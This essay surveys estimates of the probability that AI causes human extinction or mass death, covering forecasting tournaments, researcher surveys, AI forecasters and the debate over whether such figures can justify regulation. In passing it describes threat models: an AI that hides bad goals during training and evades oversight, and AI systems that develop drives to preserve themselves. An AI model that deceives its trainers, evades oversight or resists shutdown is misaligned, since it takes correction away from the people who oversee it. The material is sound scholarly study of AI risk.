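Both groups thought that killing everyone was much less likely than killing a tenth of everyone, and some of the arguments their teams recorded help to explain why. Some forecasters argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort to hunt them down. Others answered that an AI might kill people without hunting them, by using up resources they need or making the environment uninhabitable. They also pointed out that it might need to succeed only once.

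The tournament's AI experts estimated a probability of catastrophe by 2100 more than twice as high as LEAP's experts did four years later. Only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and LEAP asked a different and much larger group, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a follow-up in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the risk work on the question together. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people live comfortably under machine rule would not have counted.

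### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The organisers randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked for the probability that they would do so within 100 years. The third asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

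On the question with no time limit, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. On the question with a 100-year limit, the mean was about 14%. The median was 5% or 10% depending on the question, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, though news reports often quote 5% as the survey's result. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

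People who work on the problem full time give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about threats to humanity's survival. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

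The question behind the 25% figure mentioned neither AI nor killing, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant further possibility. A third would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence on the future, even with no humans left. Because they read the question differently, respondents could agree about what will happen and still give different numbers.

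*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports even higher estimates from 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The attendees answered the researchers' question from 2023, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range after it. Most people who go to a talk about a book with that title are already interested in the danger, and the added assumption may also have raised the answers.

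### The 3% that is not a probability

A figure of 3% also circulates and is easily mistaken for a P(doom). Nature reported it on 21 April 2026, and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* traces it to a survey from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part in the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses.

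The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 written answers. The team sorted these by topic, allowing up to three topics per answer, and classed 3.4% under existential risk, 4% under alignment and control, and 1% under disempowerment. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their biggest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, because they think that asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their views are. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and is certain that it will put millions out of work, could reasonably have answered "jobs". The result is good evidence that extinction was not what most AI researchers worried about in mid-2024, but it doesn't conflict with a median of 5%.

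### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks AI models similar questions every week. Each model generates its own web searches and uses the results to produce a probability with a short rationale. The institute takes the median probability from four leading models, each from a different family.

On 10 September 2026, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the median of the human experts in Wave 9. Individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute includes models because one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026.

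In November, Kauk asked 241 models the question that researchers had answered in 2023 (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement is less impressive because 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached the figure independently, and that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

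### What individuals have said

Well-known researchers mostly give their figures in interviews, where they don't have to define the event. In September 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute described this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Newspapers, which have less forecasting expertise, will surely confuse the two as well.

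Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his figure as 50%, citing a list on Wikipedia. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Scribner also reports the two extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, says that any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters of 2022 also thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI, by almost two to one, to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

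Other prominent people have made strong statements without giving a number. In May 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign that with a P(doom) of 1% or 50%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. Axios reported that he wrote that week that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Yudkowsky's position is the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano and Yudkowsky are both predicting what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, and neither prediction includes how likely that is.

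### The figures side by side

In this table, "mass death" means a global catastrophe caused by AI. When a row lists several dates, its figures are in the same order.

| Who | When | Sample | Event forecast | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Panel of over 300 | Mass death | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO | September 2026 | 4 AI models | Mass death | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
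| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | Mass death | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | 30 | Mass death | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.35%, 5%, 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | 29 | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
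| Adversarial collaboration | Published 2024 | 22 in two groups | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Kauk's language models | November 2026 | 241 | Same question as the AI researchers | None | Median 10% |
| Harvard audience | March 2026 | 89 | Same question, if companies go unimpeded | None | Median 40–60% before talk, 60–80% after |
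| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | 1 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 1 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hinton | Reported September 2026 | 1 | Extinction from AI | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Yampolskiy | Reported September 2026 | 1 | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | 99.99% |

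### How much of the spread is disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, one median forecast of AI risk is 0.0001% and another is 12%, which is 120,000 times as high. We can get from one to the other by changing one thing at a time, so the gap alone doesn't show that the forecasts are worthless.

1. Start with the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. If we move the date to 2100, the same people give 0.38%, which is 3,800 times as high.
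2. Keep the date at 2100 and change the event from extinction to the death of more than 10% of humanity. The superforecasters now give 2.13%, or 5.6 times as much.
3. Keep the date and the event, and ask the AI experts instead. They give 12%, which is another 5.6 times as much.

Only the last step involves any disagreement. The first two steps together multiply the figure by more than 21,000, and both come from asking the same people a different question.

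The size of the disagreement depends on the question. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction by 2100, the gap is about eightfold. So real disagreement accounts for a factor of somewhere between 6 and 200, and the rest of the 120,000-fold gap comes from differences in the date and the event. Perhaps the factor of 200 shouldn't worry us much, since both groups thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, at one chance in 5,000 and one in a million.

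The safety leaders' 25% is more than 80 times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for 2030, but only five times the 5% they gave for 2100, which was the safety leaders' horizon. We can't convert the figures any further because the two groups were asked about different events. Limiting LEAP's question to extinction would lower the 5%, while adding permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI would raise it. The actual disagreement could easily be larger than a factor of five, or very small.

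#### What the forecaster assumes

Estimates also depend on whether they assume that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) separates the overall probability of doom from the probability once such AI exists. If you think there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do, your overall P(doom) is 10% (ignoring the risk from weaker systems). You could truthfully answer 10% or 20%, depending on whether the question assumes that transformative AI is built.

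After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The later question didn't specify AI as the cause, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference between estimates made with and without this assumption should shrink as powerful AI comes to look inevitable, because assuming something nearly certain hardly changes a forecast.

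To work out the benefit of a coercive law, we need the risk with the law and the risk without it. An ordinary forecast gives neither, because it averages over everything governments might do. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert who expects governments to step in, and expects this to work, will give a low P(doom) for that reason, so the low figure isn't evidence that governments don't need to step in. Respondents to the Harvard question were told to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded, which avoids this problem, but they were a book-talk audience.

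#### What remains

None of these conversions explains the gap in the adversarial collaboration, because both groups answered the same question with the same deadline. After they had spent weeks trying to understand each other, the concerned group's figure was still about 170 times the sceptics'. The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about experts in general, but it does show that some of the disagreement is real. The gap narrowed to a factor of 32 when the institute asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with a median of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

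On the multiplicative model, the choice of event can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. LEAP's 5% is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. If AI killed exactly a tenth, or 830 million people, the expected loss would be about 42 million lives. A 5% chance of extinction would be an expected loss of 415 million. The smallest figure in the table, the superforecasters' one in a million for extinction by 2030, is an expected loss of 8,300 lives. That is more than the thousand that would permit torture in the ticking-bomb example, but a measure would have to eliminate the whole risk to save 8,300 lives in expectation.

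## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on

Expected losses like these are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and wonders what a sensible estimate would look like.

### Where the numbers come from

Most people who give a P(doom) think over the arguments and pick a number by gut judgement. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows how modesty can distort these guesses. He imagines a friend, Ed, who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific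 estimate of 1 in 14,000. Other biases can make estimates too low. For example, people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, so they underestimate the chance of disasters.

Splitting the question into steps looks more rigorous. Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out a series of premises that together lead to catastrophe and estimates P(doom) from them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four main ways:

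- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: some AI systems would destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. So they estimate the chance that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. If every safeguard has the same chance of working, the results look like this:

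| Chance that each safeguard works | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9⁴ | 66% |
| 40% | 0.6⁴ | 13% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| 60% | 0.4⁴ | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.1⁴ | 0.01% |

The jump from 66% to 0.01% is dramatic, but the middle rows are more worrying. Few people could explain why they give alignment a 60% chance rather than 40%, yet making that change at every step divides the answer by five. Someone who says "between 5% and 25%" for each safeguard ends up with a P(doom) anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper puts the bottom of that range at 24%, which seems to be a slip.)

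People can also go wrong by treating connected steps as independent. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. As titotal points out, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Similarly, an AI clever enough to hide bad goals during training would probably also be good at evading oversight. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier failures, but these conditional estimates still come from gut judgement.

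In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that one working safeguard is always enough. A technical plateau would not help if fairly ordinary AI systems, spread through politics, the economy and the military, slowly weakened those institutions until a shock brought them down. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without a single all-powerful bank. If she is right, multiplying the probabilities of the four failures leaves out some of the risk.

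Cappelen and colleagues conclude that P(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%". They count near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as doom, as well as extinction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years, so their 5% isn't directly comparable with a forecast of extinction by 2100.

You can also extend a trend in real data. titotal tries this with terrorism, using a catalogue of over 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, in a fairly regular pattern. If you extend the trend line until the death toll reaches everyone alive, you get a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The line fits death tolls that differ by a factor of about a thousand, and it would have to hold for another factor of ten million. If it curved down very slightly, the answer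 could be a thousand times lower. The method is even less reliable for AI, because AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have, and today's systems are not the ones that people fear will kill everyone.

### Percentages and odds

The way a question is asked can affect an estimate more than anything the respondent knows. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

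On the multiplicative model, a 2% risk is an expected loss of 166 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million risk is an expected loss of fewer than 300. A measure that removed the whole risk would meet a threshold of 100 million lives under the first estimate but miss a threshold of 1,000 under the second.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. titotal suspects that people anchor on numbers they already have in mind, since odds remind them of lotteries, while the percentages they meet in daily life are mostly between 1 and 100. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities and AI experts often have settled views, so their estimates would probably shift less than the public's did. But a tenfold shift would be enough to change which measures an estimate could justify, and the survey doesn't show how far experts' estimates would shift.

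### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these numbers at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, so there is no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a probability.
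2. There is no theory good enough to deduce the probability instead.
3. Nobody has a track record on events this rare and distant, so we can't simply trust the best forecasters.
4. A state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number without a basis can't provide one.

They conclude that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development.

#### Reference classes

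People have tried to estimate extinction risk from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that insurers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. An insurer that compared you with a different set of drivers might change its estimate of your accident risk by 20%.

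Forecasters can do well even when the right comparison is unclear, so it would be a mistake to wait for a perfect one. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", their estimate had risen to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could watch an army gathering at a border, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times, so their success is only weak evidence that anyone can forecast an unprecedented event well.

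#### Theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen one destroy a civilisation. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Researchers have no equivalent physics for estimating the risk from AI. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether humans would lose control of it.

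Cappelen and colleagues would reply that sceptics rely on untested assumptions too. A sceptic might think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. To keep P(doom) under 5%, the sceptic must also think that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail, and should have to justify that figure.

This is a fair demand, but you could make it about almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor use a forecast that aliens will land as their example of a number nobody should take on trust. Aliens will destroy us only if they exist nearby, choose to come here, are hostile and can beat us. Giving each step a 50% chance also produces 6.25%. We ignore that result because we think at least one step is extremely unlikely. People disagree about whether any step towards AI catastrophe is that unlikely, and multiplying the probabilities can't settle the disagreement.

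### Track records

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust by being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good, except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

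That seems too strong, because we can check the events she put at 1% separately from her overall score. If these were really one-in-a-million events, about 300 of them would be enough to show that her estimates were too high, since if each had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them would happen. If her lowest estimate were 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 events. It is harder to tell whether a forecaster who is sensible about rare floods and coups is also sensible about AI, and more forecasts of floods and coups wouldn't settle that.

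So far, forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions has been little help in deciding whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the tournament. Participants' accuracy on these had essentially no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends, although taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

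Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low estimates of AI risk, especially for the near future. It isn't a strong one, since someone could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people.

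#### A million forecasts

Forecasts by large groups are generally good. *The knowability of the future* analysed about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, which were bets on events in twelve domains, from hours to years ahead. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 and that the markets were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. According to Blizovsky's Hebrew-language *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), they overestimated the likelihood of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections.

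If the same bias affected forecasts of AI catastrophe, they would be too high. But the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so it is hard to know whether to adjust their forecasts of catastrophe up or down. Prediction markets on extinction have another problem, because nobody who correctly bet on extinction would be alive to collect the winnings. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, some Metaculus users have joked about betting low on such questions because they won't get a score if everyone is dead.

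#### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

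Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim about them in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the benchmark's human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The copier line* checked 527 entries on the same benchmark and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat the market price.

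Even if the parity is real, it applies to short-range questions. Metaculus's spring 2026 contest used 297 questions that resolved between January and May. A system that learns mostly from markets and frequent feedback will have neither when it forecasts extinction.

AI systems are also weaker at forecasting what a policy such as a ban would change. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. If governments would ban AI training only after a frightening accident, futures with a ban would be more dangerous than futures without one, and an accurate forecast could make the ban look harmful. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on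 a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing.

Forecasters also still struggle to predict AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, but it has since solved one.

One partial remedy is to forecast warning signs. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes tournaments on events that could lead towards a catastrophe and whose outcomes will be known soon enough to check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths, which Harford likes for the same reason. If small disasters arrive sooner than forecasters expected, people should worry more about large ones. These forecasts won't help much, though, if the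 first serious failure causes extinction.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification". They note that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They think this shows how badly people interpret such numbers. But without the number, we would have learned little about her view of the risk from the word "techno-optimist".

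Their own advice also depends on judgements of probability. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. Leaving out the numbers makes these claims harder to check and doesn't make them more certain.

Giving a range would be more honest than giving a single number. Someone who says "between 0.1% and 20%" admits that the evidence doesn't single out any number in between. But we can't tell from a range whether it is wide because the evidence conflicts or because there is hardly any.

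Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, tries to separate these. Imagine a die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star? You could give three answers:

- 1/6, because you know of one star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour.
- 4/6, because only two faces are definitely blank. This is Plausibility, which is what remains after you subtract the evidence against.
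- 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars. This is an ordinary estimate of probability.

For AI, a forecaster would divide her confidence between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. Her probability of catastrophe is the amount for, divided by the total of the amounts for and against. A forecaster who reports 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance has a P(doom) of 25%. So does one who reports 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, though by her own account she knows almost nothing. Anyone about to coerce people on the basis of a P(doom) would want to know how much ignorance the forecaster reported with it.

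The method has problems of its own. Suppose one expert assigns 15% confidence to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest uncommitted because they don't know, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn admits this is an important shortcoming, and warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. People also have less practice at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probabilities. The two measures seem most useful as extra questions for a forecaster who has given a single number.

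### A range on both sides of the threshold

Suppose an official puts the chance that AI causes extinction between 0.1% and 20%, which is close to the gap between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration. She is considering a ban that would halve the risk, whatever it is. The ban must save at least 100 million lives in expectation to meet its threshold. With 8.3 billion people alive, it must therefore lower the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points, so the risk without it must be at least 2.4%. Her range includes values above and below that.

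The ban lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points at the bottom of her range, which saves about 4 million lives in expectation, and by 10 points at the top, which saves 830 million.

A rule that is cautious about coercion would allow the ban only if it met the threshold at the bottom of the range, which it doesn't. A permissive rule would allow the ban if it met the threshold at the top, which it does. People who fear extinction more than coercion might well call the first rule permissive and the second cautious.

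Whether the middle of the range justifies the ban depends on how the official calculates it. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, which would justify the ban, but the geometric mean, the natural midpoint when estimates differ by large factors, is 1.4%, which is too low. If the official instead gives each end of the range a weight, the ban becomes permissible once the top end gets about 12% of the weight.

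For other thresholds, the width of the range makes no difference:

| Threshold | Cautious rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | Allows | Allows |
| 100 million lives | Forbids | Allows |
| 1 billion lives | Forbids | Forbids |

An unreliable estimate can be good enough for some decisions. The official needs a better estimate only if the measure's threshold is between about 4 million and 830 million lives.

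This assumes that the ban would halve the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to increase it. If the ban might do so, then in the worst case it causes deaths, and the cautious rule forbids it at any threshold. Both rules also depend on whose estimates set the ends of the range. A single person who puts the risk at zero could block any coercive measure under the cautious rule. Under the permissive rule, a government may do more when less is known, because ignorance widens the range. Neither rule is acceptable unless unreasonable estimates are excluded.

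### Whether coercion needs better evidence

A hunch may be reason enough for Gowers to spend his own time on AI safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs more. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People who would benefit from those models can fairly ask why they should give them up, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor examine reasons why estimates might be too high and set aside reasons why they might be too low, because they think advocates of restrictions should have to defend the high estimates they rely on.

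A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies ought to be helpful whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

The principle that the state may never act on a disputed belief also has a problem, because it lets developers act on theirs by default. "This system is safe enough to build" is another controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and a developer who acts on it exposes everybody else to the consequences. The state does have special duties because it can imprison people, but protecting people from each other is one of those duties.

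Someone might also object that a higher evidential standard counts the wrongness of coercion twice, since the threshold already requires more severe measures to save more lives. I think this objection fails, at least for estimates like these, because the threshold sets how much good a measure must do, while the evidential standard sets how sure we must be that it would do it. A 25% estimate backed by years of data and one backed by almost nothing give the same expected number of lives saved, but only the first gives the people being coerced a reason they can examine.

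The precautionary principle is often proposed as a way to act without good evidence. Very roughly, it rules out policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh shows that it has the same problem as a probability floor in the example of the hundred companies. It permits each release of a slightly better AI system but may recommend caution about the whole series, and better estimates wouldn't remove the conflict.

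Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that coercion needs better evidence than voluntary precaution, but wrong to set a standard that only uncontroversial beliefs could meet. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence for measures that place a heavier burden on the people they bind or are harder to undo. A government could require developers to report dangerous capabilities when estimates of the risk vary widely but the highest are alarming, because reporting is a fairly small burden and would help to narrow the range. For a ban lasting decades, it should be able to show either that the ban is justified even if the risk is near the bottom of the range, or why the lower estimates are mistaken.

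## Whose estimate should count

Excluding unreasonable estimates is hard because somebody has to decide whose estimates to keep. For example, the official whose ban would halve the risk of extinction may impose it only if it would save at least 100 million lives in expectation, which requires a risk of at least 2.4%. When asked the same question in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. She may therefore impose the ban if she believes the experts, but not if she believes the superforecasters.

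### AI researchers and safety specialists

Building today's AI systems is a different skill from judging whether anyone could control much more capable ones, though it seems natural to ask the builders first because they know how the systems work and fail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's comparison that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

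Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and only 9% worked on AI safety. He asked how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

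Participants who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. Another of these ideas was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. If so, an official could give less weight to researchers who haven't read them. Field's data support his suggestion only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It's also unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or follows from it, since people who already worry about AI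 have more reason to read about its dangers.

Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The texts hardly changed participants' opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, you would expect the texts to have some effect. And 51% thought that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves, so many participants had the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

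Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more eager to answer. Most of the few safety researchers who responded came from the fellowship programme where he ran the survey.

Safety specialists have read the arguments as part of their job. Field asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But people are more likely to choose safety work if they already think the danger is great. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a major threat.

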